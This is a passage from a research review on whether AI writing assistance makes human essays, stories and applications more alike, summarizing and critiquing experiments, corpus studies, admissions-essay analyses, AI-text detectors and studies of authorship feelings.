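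*Voice Under Revision* (2026) compares how three models rewrote personal narratives, with instructions that included an explicit request to preserve the author's voice. It measures 13 markers of style, such as vocabulary richness and signs of informal writing. All three models shifted all 13 markers in the same direction. The request to preserve the voice made the changes smaller but mostly left their direction the same.

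In the story trial, writers most often asked the model for edits, and heavy adopters returned to it for partial edits throughout the session. If each rewrite nudges the text toward the same style, a late request to smooth the prose could undo some of the variety the writer had added by hand. Nobody has tested this directly, though researchers could do so using the session records that Jo and Raghavan have published.

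## Experiments that assign the human one stage of the writing

When experiments let people use a chatbot freely, those who keep little of the model's text may have had unusual ideas to begin with. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which part of the writing the person does. Early experiments offered only one kind of AI help, such as the next sentence or an idea for a plot. More recently, Li and colleagues had AI carry out every stage of writing a story except one.

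### Suggestions from two related models

Padmakumar and He had their freelance writers produce essays in sets of three: one alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a related model that OpenAI had further trained on human feedback. They collected 100 essays of each kind across ten topics. For each essay written with a model, writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times.

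The average similarity between the essays' key points, measured by shared word sequences, was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was significant, although writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from either model. By one count, 94% of the key points were distinct in essays written alone, and 88% in those written with InstructGPT.

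This supports Zhang and colleagues' argument that training on human preferences narrows a model's output, though the two models may have differed in other ways. The extra similarity came mainly from the model's text; the parts that writers typed themselves stayed as varied as before. In the reactive writing study, by contrast, suggested topics carried over into what people typed. That study's assistant was deliberately slanted, which probably made any influence easier to detect.

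### A three-sentence idea for a story

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) limited AI to the start of writing. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote without AI. The rest could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, either once or up to five times, and 88% of them asked at least once. Another 600 people then rated the stories, at first without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

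Readers rated the stories 5.4% more novel when writers could get one idea from AI, and 8.1% more novel when they could get five, than when they could get none. The benefit went mostly to writers who had done poorly on the unrelated-words test that Wenger and Kenett also used. With five ideas available, their stories scored about as well as those of the writers who had done best on the test.

The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. Doshi and Hauser report these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among unaided stories. That range depends on the two most extreme stories, so the percentages can't be compared with figures from other studies.

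Access to more ideas improved the stories' ratings but did little to restore variety. Writers who could request up to five ideas asked for 2.55 on average, all from the same model. Stories in both AI groups were about 5% more similar to the AI ideas than unaided stories were, which suggests that writers anchored on those ideas even though they wrote the stories themselves.

### Suggestions that lean toward one culture

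Texts can also become more alike when one group of writers starts to write like another. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indian and 58 American participants wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half of the participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o whenever they paused.

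The average cosine similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. A program trained to identify the writer's country was right for 90.6% of the unaided texts and 83.5% of the AI-assisted ones. For the emails, which gave writers little reason to mention anything specific to their culture, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it. That is only slightly better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right for 55% of the AI-assisted emails, but the result comes from only 65 emails.

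AI moved the Indian texts toward unaided American writing more than it moved the American texts toward unaided Indian writing. The first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. One participant who had AI help described Diwali largely through lights, sweets and family gatherings, while one who wrote alone mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi. But Indian participants also took more of their text from the suggestions (53%, against 42% for Americans), which could partly explain why their writing shifted more.

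It isn't clear that Indian participants compensated by editing more. They changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. Agarwal and colleagues report this difference as significant, but their test treats 100 resamples of the same data as independent observations. The resamples vary enough that chance could easily produce a gap of four percentage points. Their similarity tests also overstate certainty because they treat every pair of texts as independent.

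### Ghostwriter or sounding board

Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, asked experts and non-experts to write advertising copy with and without a model. When participants used the model, it either produced most of the text as a "ghostwriter" or gave feedback on what the person had written as a "sounding board". The researchers then ran the ads on social media and counted the clicks.

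Feedback from the model improved non-experts' ads. Ghostwriting by the model brought no significant benefit and made experts' ads worse, which Chen and Chan attribute to anchoring on the model's text. An expert who starts from the model's draft may do worse than one who starts from nothing, even if free to edit it.

Clicks don't measure how much an ad differs from other ads. According to the abstract of *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, feedback brought the non-experts' ads closer in meaning to those by experts. The ads may therefore have improved partly by becoming more alike, which would help a company that wants clicks but reduce collective diversity.

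### Writing first or prompting first

A writer can also work alone first and use AI later. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with neither. In a final session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written unaided could use it.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) summarizes the main findings: ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain areas and remained less engaged when they later wrote without the tool. Only 18 people took part in the final session, about nine in each direction of the switch.

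Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that the results should be read more conservatively because they contain inconsistencies and the sample was small for the number of comparisons. Brain connectivity is also at best an indirect sign of the essay's content. The experiment gives little reason to think that writing first and prompting later makes the finished text more original.

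### The pooled size of the effect

These experiments used different tasks and measures, so their results are hard to compare directly. A meta-analysis puts such results on a common scale by dividing each difference by the spread of the scores:

$$d=\frac{\text{average similarity with AI}-\text{average similarity without AI}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, gives the pooled effect as *d* = 0.334. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen AI-assisted text would be more typical of its group than a randomly chosen unaided text is of its own about 59% of the time. With no effect, the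 figure would be 50%.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated a much larger loss of diversity: 0.86 standard deviations, equivalent to about 73% on the same comparison. It used only six results from four studies, with a margin of error from 0.40 to 1.33, and leaving out one outlying result reduced the estimate to 0.66. One of the four studies also seems, from its title, to compare stories by people with stories by 60 models, which would not show what happens when people use AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate draws on far more evidence, and their method allows for several results coming from the same study.

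*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports results for four kinds of task: divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art. The increase in uniformity was largest in idea generation, where people look for solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation. It was smaller when people listed unusual uses for an everyday object, a divergent-thinking task, perhaps because so many answers are acceptable. The researchers found no strong evidence of differences among divergent thinking, writing and visual art.

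In a few of the studies, people did a new task after they had stopped using AI, and some of the similarity seemed to carry over to the new work. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. Their data also come mostly from text-based tools, so the result may not apply to other creative software.

The pooled average of 0.334 is small for any one writer but could add up if millions of people used similar models. It combines studies in which people received ideas, accepted suggestions or worked more freely with AI, so it can't show which stage of the writing people should do themselves.

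### A story passed through six stages

Li and colleagues tested this with writing chains in which a new contributor handled each step. The first planned the story and the second wrote it. Two rounds of reviewing and revising followed, so every complete chain produced a draft and two revised versions. All contributors saw the writing prompt and the material they needed from the previous stage, and all had the goal of making the story as creative as possible.

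The researchers compared six arrangements. People filled all four roles in one, GPT-4 Turbo filled all four in another, and in the remaining four, people took one role while GPT-4 Turbo did the rest. The researchers planned 24 chains for each arrangement, six for each of four prompts. The 333 human contributors, recruited on Prolific, had up to 20 minutes and agreed not to use AI.

To keep AI out of the human stages, the researchers blocked pasting, recorded typing behavior and asked people whether they had used AI. They still dropped 40 of the 467 stories, including later versions built on suspect contributions. Several people in different chains had submitted the same off-topic story about a dragon and a world without pain, which suggested an outside source. A separate group of 227 people rated the remaining 427 stories.

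All-human chains scored 4.35 out of 7 for creativity, and all-AI chains scored 5.10. The table shows diversity (one minus average similarity) among stories written for the same prompt, and its last column shows how much of the gap between all-AI and all-human chains each arrangement closed.

| Who did the work | Diversity | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| People did everything | 0.53 | 100% |
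| People revised, AI did the rest | 0.401 | 62% |
| A person planned, AI did the rest | 0.358 | 49% |
| A person wrote the draft, AI did the rest | 0.278 | 26% |
| People reviewed, AI did the rest | 0.214 | 7% |
| AI did everything | 0.19 | 0% |

(One sentence in the paper prints "Human Review" beside 0.401, but the rest of the results make clear that the figure belongs to revising.)

The percentages are approximate. The four middle figures are for the final versions. Li and colleagues don't say which version the figures for all-human and all-AI chains are for, and diversity changed between versions.

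Human revision removed about 62% of the extra similarity. In Jo and Raghavan's story trial, it removed between two-thirds and four-fifths. Although the experiments used different encoders and tasks, both suggest that people who rework AI drafts can recover much, but not all, of the lost variety.

The comparison between roles isn't quite even. Li and colleagues describe the amount of human participation as fixed, but the chains included two rounds of reviewing and revising, so those with human revision had two people working on the text, while those with human planning had one. Despite the extra person, revision didn't lead to significantly more diversity than planning (p = 0.06), and two human reviewers made almost no difference.

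### Why a plan survives better than a draft

The story drafts were about equally diverse whether a person had written the plan or the draft. Diversity then fell as AI revised the drafts into final versions, by 0.04 when a person had written the plan and by 0.076 when a person had written the draft.

A likely reason is that the AI revisers changed the wording most and usually kept the characters and events. When a person writes the plan, the model writes the prose from the start, so the stories differ mostly in their characters and events. When a person writes the draft, some of the variety comes from the wording, so more of it is open to change in revision. The writers had also worked from AI plans, which probably gave their stories some common material, an effect Li and colleagues describe as anchoring.

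Abdulhai and colleagues showed that models push essays in the same direction, but didn't measure whether the essays became more alike. In the chains that started from human-written drafts, stories did become more alike as AI revised them. The models were told to make each story more creative, so a request to correct the grammar might have a smaller effect.

Diversity also fell in the all-human chains, by 0.11, which was more than in any arrangement where AI revised a human contribution. Some of this drop may come from people bringing stray drafts back to the prompt. For example, one writer ignored a prompt about an AI and wrote about a young man asleep on a bench. The next person turned the scene into an AI waking up in a body. This made the story more like the others, and its creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

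People had the opposite effect when they revised AI drafts, raising diversity by 0.23 over two rounds. Human revision therefore doesn't always increase variety, but it seems to help more when the original drafts are more alike.

### What people cut and what models reword

To see how contributors changed the stories, Li and colleagues divided each story into narrative elements, such as characters and causes. Something counted as an element if removing it would change a one-sentence summary of the story. Another model, Grok 4.6, then labeled what each contributor did to each element.

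People introduced new elements in 51% of their operations, compared with 37% for AI. They also dropped elements (14%) and transformed them (8%), changing what an element was or what it did in the story. In one all-human chain, a revision turned a scene in which the double of a character named Jackie explains their world into a conversation in which another character, James, explains it. The draft had ended with a hint that Jackie had fallen from a cliff, but a later reviser cut that ending and had James catch her.

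AI mostly paraphrased (44%) or elaborated (10%). In a time-travel story, it expanded a brief mention of a man's murder into a scene with a secluded courtyard and masked conspirators, which made the scene more vivid but didn't change the plot. Two chains written entirely by AI from the same prompt each produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. The stories differed mainly in how they set up his background.

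A model assigned the labels, and the researchers' automatic check tested only whether they were structurally consistent with the codebook. The labels also cover only the all-human and all-AI chains. Li and colleagues say that people dropped and transformed elements in AI drafts too, which fits the large rise in diversity, but the published percentages don't show how often this happened.

In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, by contrast, most of the professional writers' edits to AI paragraphs kept the meaning. Those writers were correcting faults in single paragraphs, while the revisers in the chains had a whole short story and were told to add their own creativity. People may be willing to change an AI plot when asked to, but leave it alone when they think their job is to fix the sentences.

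### Telling the model what to change

Human reviewers read each story and wrote at least 100 words on its strengths, its weaknesses and how to make it more creative. In every version, the diversity of the resulting stories was indistinguishable from that of all-AI chains. According to Li and colleagues, the revisers mostly ignored the advice.

The reviewers' task resembles re-prompting a chatbot with comments on its draft, so the result suggests that such comments may do little for variety. But the reviewers saw the story once and never learned whether the model had followed their suggestions. A chatbot user can read the new version, repeat a request, or dictate the ending. Comments like "make the ending less predictable" also leave the new ending to the model, whereas a plan specifies what happens.

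Planning is the role most like writing a detailed first prompt. The plans had to be at least 60 words long, and the instructions suggested including the main characters and central conflict. The result therefore supports the idea in the theory of costly prompting that a model produces more varied texts when people tell it more about what they want.

### How much diversity is worth

Reviewing produced the highest average creativity rating of the four human roles (5.33), and revising the lowest (4.54). To find the best role for different goals, Li and colleagues combined the two outcomes into one score:

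$$U=u\,Z_{\text{diversity}}+(1-u)\,Z_{\text{creativity}}$$

Each *Z* is the number of standard deviations an arrangement lies above or below the average. The weight given to diversity, *u*, ranges from 0, where only creativity counts, to 1, where only diversity counts.

| Weight on diversity (*u*) | Best role for the human |
|---|---|
| Below 0.199 | Reviewing |
| 0.199 to 0.502 | Planning |
| Above 0.502 | Revising |

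Writing the draft was never the best choice. The switching points also show what each change of role costs. Two roles tie when the weighted gain in diversity equals the weighted loss in creativity:

$$u\times\text{gain}=(1-u)\times\text{loss}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{\text{loss}}{\text{gain}}=\frac{u}{1-u}$$

At 0.199 the ratio is about 0.25, so moving the person from reviewing to planning lowers creativity by about a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of diversity gained. At 0.502 it is about 1, so moving from planning to revising lowers creativity by about as much as it raises diversity. Planning therefore adds some diversity with a smaller proportional loss of creativity, while revising makes sense for people who value diversity at least as much as creativity ratings.

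Reporting the switching points to three decimals overstates their precision. After correction for multiple comparisons, the four human roles didn't differ significantly in creativity. The only significant difference from either benchmark was that stories with human reviewers scored higher than all-human ones. The evidence that human revision lowers creativity is therefore weak. The evidence that human planning keeps creativity at the AI's level is also weak, because an experiment with about 24 chains per arrangement could easily miss a real difference.

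Li and colleagues also asked people how much they enjoyed their role, and reviewers enjoyed theirs less than writers did. Adding enjoyment to the score changed the results only slightly, and writing the draft became the best role only when enjoyment made up almost the whole score. People in all roles felt they had contributed about equally to the story's creativity, although reviewers had hardly affected its diversity.

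### One old model and a stranger at every stage

The experiment used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, and limited its variety by using a moderately low temperature and the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's chance choices, for every story. The researchers reran the all-AI chains with a higher temperature and new seeds, and separately with a different persona for each AI contributor. Both changes raised diversity, but not to the level of the all-human chains. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap, which newer models might narrow or widen.

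The stories were also very short. The AI's revisions were limited to 300 words, and people had to write only 100. In a story of that length, a plan can determine nearly everything that happens, and a reviser has time to rework the whole text. With a novel or a long report, a short plan would leave many more choices to the model, and a person with 20 minutes could change only a small part. Neither the writers nor the raters were professionals, and professionals might have judged the AI stories less favorably.

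The biggest difference from ordinary writing is that each person handled only one stage of a text. The planner never saw the draft, and the revisers had no plan of their own to compare it with. The revisers may therefore have felt freer to discard the plot than someone who had asked for it. The fixed order also leaves out writers who move back and forth between planning and writing, discovering their plot as they go. No chain combined human planning with human revision, although people who write a detailed prompt and then edit the result by hand do both.

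## Essays, stories and articles in circulation: what large text collections show

People in experiments write short texts that few others will read. Collections of published stories, articles and application essays show what people submit when the text matters to them. But nobody recorded the prompts or drafts behind these texts, so researchers have to infer AI use from a text's date or wording.

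### Writing complexity after ChatGPT

The largest such study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), covers more than 880,000 texts. About 778,000 of them come from three collections that start in 2018: stories from a Reddit forum, local news from the Patch websites, and abstracts of computer science papers on arXiv.

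The researchers gave each text five scores for complexity, such as the variety of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated how much these scores varied among the texts of each month, and fitted a line that could jump or bend when ChatGPT came out:

$$\text{variance}_m=b_0+b_1\,\text{time}_m+b_2\,\text{onset}_m+b_3\,\text{post}_m$$

*Onset* is 0 before the release and 1 after it, so *b*<sub>2</sub> measures a sudden change. *Post* counts the time since the release, so *b*<sub>3</sub> measures a change in the trend. A second test checked whether the share of texts a detector classified as AI helped predict the variance in later months.

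| Collection | Variance before ChatGPT | Sudden change at release | Trend after release | Did the AI share predict variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | Falling | None detected | Fell faster | Yes |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | Fell | Yes |
| Patch news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Fell | No |

Variance fell in all three collections, but it dropped suddenly only in the news articles, where the AI share did not predict it. Few local reporters can have relied on ChatGPT in its first weeks, so something else may have changed at Patch. The prediction test for Reddit used the previous 20 months of both series, so it fitted about 40 coefficients to about 60 months of data, and the result could easily be due to overfitting. The link to AI is most convincing for the paper abstracts, although their variance was already falling before ChatGPT was released.

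As AI use increased, the average complexity of language rose and the differences between texts shrank. SCIMEX's news summary *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) wrongly reports that greater use of AI reduced complexity.

These scores capture only part of collective diversity, since two equally complex stories can have nothing else in common. Some of the scores also depend on length, so the variance could fall just because story lengths became more similar.

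### Polishing without changing the content

Sourati and colleagues tested the effect of AI directly by having GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They report that rewriting reduced the variance in the texts' complexity by 21–50%. Variance is in squared units, so the typical distance from the average shrank by about 11–29%.

The main results cover twelve combinations of two instructions, three models and two kinds of text. Variance fell significantly in ten of them, but rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. The grammar instruction also included "other revisions that are necessary," so the models could do more than fix errors.

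By the researchers' measure, the rewritten texts kept most of their content. The cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite was above 0.95 in 87% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because cosine similarity can stay high even when a rewrite reverses the meaning. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of Reddit texts by hand and found hardly any differences in information.

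Polishing also removed some clues to authors' traits. The researchers trained programs to guess these traits from original texts, then tested them on the rewrites. For age group, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.351 to 0.260, where random guessing scores 0.244. For five other traits, including personality and political party, accuracy stayed well above chance. A program trained on polished text might have done better, so some of the lost clues may have changed form rather than disappeared.

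In this experiment, a person wrote the text and the model made the last change. People who edit AI drafts work in the opposite order, so the experiment doesn't show how much variety their editing restores.

### Do styles converge or split?

In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025) argue that writing is not simply becoming more uniform. (This is a different Doshi from the one who ran the story experiment with Hauser.) They find that people write more about AI than before, while their styles change in different directions. They present this as a study of creative writing, but their texts, which date from 2021 to 2024, are computer science papers and messages from the chat platform Discord.

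To measure how far a text resembles writing from the chatbot era, Doshi and Li compare how predictable it is to two language models. The older model learned only from text written before 2022, and the newer one is Llama 3:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{-\ln P_{\text{older}}(x)}{\text{characters in }x}-\frac{-\ln P_{\text{newer}}(x)}{\text{characters in }x}$$

*P* is the probability that a model gives to text *x*. A large gap means the newer model predicts the text much better. The gap could reflect an AI-like style or a subject that became common only after 2022. Doshi and Li report that the patterns held after they adjusted for topic.

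They then grouped 2,100 Discord users by how their writing had changed since ChatGPT's release:

- Adopters (370 people) moved toward the newer pattern.
- Resistors (442) kept their distance from it.
- Pragmatists (866) changed their style moderately but wrote more about AI.

The other 422 users, a fifth of the total, didn't fit any group. The groups' names suggest deliberate choices, but Doshi and Li didn't ask anyone whether they used AI or were trying to avoid sounding like it. The adopters' vocabulary also became less varied, whereas other researchers have found more varied vocabulary in AI text than in human text. Some adopters may simply have changed how they chat.

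The two studies' conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Sourati and colleagues measure how much texts differ from one another, while Doshi and Li measure how much each author's writing differs from their own earlier work. Suppose four writers have complexity scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The first moves up to 4, the last moves down to 6, and the other two stay where they are. The writers show three patterns of change (up, down and none), yet the variance of their scores has dropped from 5 to 1. Writers can therefore change in different ways while their texts become more alike.

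Texts can also share themes without sharing plots or arguments. Doshi and Li counted words related to AI, and people had good reason to discuss AI more in 2023 whether or not a chatbot helped them write.

The studies disagree more on timing. In Doshi and Li's data, the average gap rose by 23% on Discord and 15% in papers by mid-2023, then fell back almost to where it began. Doshi and Li suggest that writers had begun to avoid phrases associated with AI. Newer chatbots that write differently could produce the same reversal. Sourati and colleagues found that the variance of abstracts kept falling, but they fitted a single straight line to the two years after ChatGPT's release, which would hide a late recovery.

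Comparing people who use AI with people who don't shows more clearly who is converging. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) reports that after ChatGPT's release, junior researchers who revised with GPT moved closer to the style of senior researchers, and non-native English speakers who revised with it moved closer to the style of native speakers. Junior and non-native researchers who didn't revise with GPT showed no such shift. This is consistent with AI causing the convergence, but researchers who revise with GPT may also be those trying hardest to match the style of their field.

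### Admissions essays

Applicants to selective universities have a reason to stand out, but they also want a clear, correct essay that answers the question. Their incentives therefore resemble a mix of the originality and quality rewards in Jo and Raghavan's trials.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to a US master's program in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant submitted five essays, and the program banned AI use. The researchers ran every essay through a commercial detector, GPTZero, and repeated the analysis with Pangram. The table shows the share of applicants with at least one essay in each category.

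| Detector and category | 2020–2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: mainly AI, high confidence | 0.5–1.4% | 21.8% | 45.1% | 56.1% |
| GPTZero: mainly AI or mixed, high confidence | 2.9–4.3% | 38.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |
| Pangram: mainly AI | 0.2–0.5% | 17.4% | 35.3% | 45.9% |
| Pangram: mainly AI or mixed | 6.3–11.9% | 47.1% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

Almost no applicants could have used a chatbot in the first three cycles, so those figures show how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing. In 2025, 56% of applicants had at least one flagged essay, but GPTZero classified 29% of the essays as mainly AI-written. Many applicants seem to have used AI for some essays and not others.

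The essays also became better written, according to a scoring program that the researchers calibrated against admissions officers' ratings. The gains were largest in grammar, style and clarity, and smaller in substance and voice. Isley and colleagues didn't measure how similar the essays were to one another.

Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, address that question more directly, using 81,663 applications to a selective US university from the 2020 to 2024 admissions cycles. In 2020, applicants with low-income fee waivers used shorter words and simpler sentences than other applicants. By 2024 the two groups' averages were nearly the same, as were those of admitted and rejected applicants. The income groups had begun to converge before ChatGPT, and they converged faster after 2023.

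Two groups of essays can have the same average word length while the essays within each group vary as much as ever, so convergence between group averages isn't the same as homogenization. The result also covers only vocabulary and readability, not the essays' content.

Lee and colleagues estimate how much of each essay resembles AI text by treating its wording as a mixture:

$$P(\text{wording})=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{human}}+\alpha\,P_{\text{AI}}$$

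The average α in 2024 was about 0.10 for applicants with fee waivers and 0.08 for others. But it was already 0.03 to 0.05 in earlier years, so a good part of the 2024 figures is probably background error.

### A penalty for sounding like AI

For the 2023 and 2024 cycles, Isley and colleagues compared admission rates. Each essay that GPTZero classified as mainly AI went with a 7.7-point lower chance of admission. But applicants who use AI may differ in other ways, so the researchers adjusted for about 400 facts from the applications, such as grades, test scores and recommendation letters. They used a method called double machine learning:

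$$Y-\hat{Y}(X)=\theta\,\bigl(D-\hat{D}(X)\bigr)+\text{error}$$

*Y* is 1 for an admitted applicant and 0 for a rejected one, *D* is the number of flagged essays, and *X* is everything else in the application. One program predicts *Y* from *X*, and another predicts *D* from *X*. The method then tests whether applicants with more flagged essays than predicted were also admitted less often than predicted.

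After adjustment, the penalty was 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for the average applicant who used AI. The adjustment removed four-fifths of the original gap, and factors missing from the data could explain some of the rest. The program changed its admissions process after seeing early results, so there is no comparable estimate for the 2025 cycle.

The program didn't use AI detectors, so any penalty had to come from what readers noticed. To see what readers could notice, the researchers gave five admissions officers 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI. In a pair with one essay from each half, the officers' ratings would correctly identify the one classified as AI about 70% of the time.

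Officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected of being AI, even after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the writing. GPTZero's classification made no detectable difference to the marks once the officers' suspicions were accounted for. This suggests that officers penalize essays that sound like AI, including some that people wrote without AI, and that a well-rewritten draft may avoid the penalty. However, the officers judged quality and AI use together, which may have made them more suspicious than usual.

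Lee and colleagues also found that applicants with more AI-like essays were admitted less often, and the association was stronger for those with fee waivers. Compared with similar applicants with an α of 0, applicants with an α of 0.13 had about 22% lower odds of admission if they had a fee waiver and 11% lower odds if they didn't. The researchers don't claim that AI caused this. Other things changed in the same years, including test requirements and, through a Supreme Court ruling, the law on race in admissions.

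### What detectors can tell about editing

A detector that labels text only as human or AI cannot accurately classify a draft that both have worked on. Newer tools therefore estimate how much AI has changed a text. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) measured the differences between human texts and AI-edited versions of them, then trained a tool to estimate the size of the change from the edited version alone.

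Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, go further and estimate the chance that AI changed each word and how large the change was. For a whole text, these combine into

$$S=Q\times M,$$

where *Q* is the share of words that AI changed and *M* is the average size of those changes. If AI lightly rephrases 80% of a text (*M* = 0.25), *S* is 0.2. If it completely replaces 20% and leaves the rest alone (*M* = 1), *S* is also 0.2. A single score can't distinguish the two, but the word-by-word estimates can. They are much better at locating edits than at judging their size: for replaced words, the correlation between estimated and actual size was only 0.38.

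AI editing also leaves different traces from AI drafting. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 features of style in human texts, AI texts, and human texts that AI had edited. AI texts had a more varied vocabulary than human ones. AI editing barely increased that variety and mainly lowered the share of nouns, verbs and other content words. The table shows how well two methods separated each pair of text types, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

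| Method | Human or AI draft | Human or AI-edited | AI-edited or AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 style features | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| EditLens (larger version) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

In all these cases, the person wrote first. Shan and colleagues explicitly exclude edited AI drafts, the kind of text most relevant to editing strategies. Bao and colleagues report that their score falls when people edit AI text, so a low score could mean either a human essay with light AI polishing or a thoroughly rewritten AI draft. In the second case, the writer may have taken the whole plot from the model.

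In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues try to solve this by using four categories instead of three to separate who created a text from who edited it. But even a correct label wouldn't show whether the editor changed the ideas or only the wording.

Detectors also disagree most about mixed texts. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of admissions essays that Pangram classified as mixed fell from about 23% to 11%, while GPTZero's share stayed at about 16%. If applicants had become better at hiding AI use, or had handed over more of the writing, the two detectors should have shown similar trends.

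### Rewritten drafts that escape the count

Most ordinary editing doesn't hide a draft's AI origin. In Hazra and colleagues' experiment, about four in five AI abstracts were still classified as AI after people edited them. The drafts that are no longer classified as AI are likely to be the most heavily rewritten, which distorts any comparison between texts a detector flags and texts it doesn't.

Take 1,000 imaginary applicants and a detector that catches only drafts left almost unchanged.

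| What applicants did | Number | Admitted | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote without AI | 400 | 20% | No |
| Submitted an AI draft almost unchanged | 400 | 14% | Yes |
| Rewrote an AI draft thoroughly | 200 | 24% | No |

Flagged applicants get in 14% of the time and unflagged ones 21.3%, which suggests an AI penalty of 7.3 points. The actual gap is only 2.7 points, since 17.3% of all AI users get in, compared with 20% of applicants who wrote alone. Applicants who rewrote their AI drafts have the highest admission rate. If only 10% of them got in, comparing flagged and unflagged applicants would instead understate the penalty, showing 2.7 points when the actual gap was 7.3.

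When Isley and colleagues also counted mixed essays, their estimate hardly changed, at 1.2 to 1.5 points per essay. This is somewhat reassuring about partly edited drafts, but not about those that both detectors classified as human.

The same problem affects comparisons of similarity. If the most thoroughly rewritten drafts are labeled human, the texts labeled AI will tend to be those closest to the model's default style, and AI-assisted writing will look more uniform than it is. The trends reported by Sourati and colleagues avoid this problem because they include every text, whatever its label. For the same reason, AI-assisted texts that the detector misses are already part of the measured variance, so they don't support the researchers' suggestion that homogenization may be greater than they measured.

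## Who counts as the author: feelings of ownership and legal rules

Admissions officers could only guess who had written an essay. Applicants know how their essays were written but may still not feel that the text is theirs, and the law may treat authorship differently. Psychologists call the feeling that something is yours psychological ownership, and people can have it with or without a legal right. Experimenters measure this feeling with ratings, whereas a copyright claim depends on what the person contributed to the text.

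### Signing a text that feels like the AI's

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to each produce four postcards from New York and post them on a blog-style website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, in 100 to 200 words, and GPT-3 wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one AI postcard, chose another from three options, and were given the last. For each text, they answered "To whom should this text belong?" on a scale from "me" to "AI", and they typed whatever they liked into the author field.

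In a study by Draxler and colleagues, the 30 participants mostly said that postcards written with AI should belong to the AI. Yet for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of them named the AI as an author, and most of the others gave only their own name. The researchers call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect.

Participants felt more in control when they could change some words, but their ownership ratings didn't differ significantly whether they edited the text, chose it or just received it. With 30 people and a cap of 30 words, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and it didn't test heavy rewriting. The ownership question was also about who *should* own the text, which is closer to a judgment about fairness than to a feeling.

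In a second experiment, 96 people each received two postcards. They were told that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha the other, although GPT-3 had written both. This time they picked the authors from a list that included "AI". For the AI postcard, 71 people (74%) credited the AI. In the first experiment, only seven of 30 (23%) had done so for a postcard they simply received. The participants were different, but the list probably explains much of the increase, because people could see that "AI" was an acceptable answer. So how often people hide the AI's part seems to depend a good deal on the form they fill in.

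Slightly more people (79) credited Sasha. Draxler and colleagues report this difference as highly significant (test statistic 31.92), but the counts in their table can't produce a value above 8. The gap of eight people may be real, but the published test doesn't establish it. Ownership ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with crediting the AI.

### What a longer prompt adds

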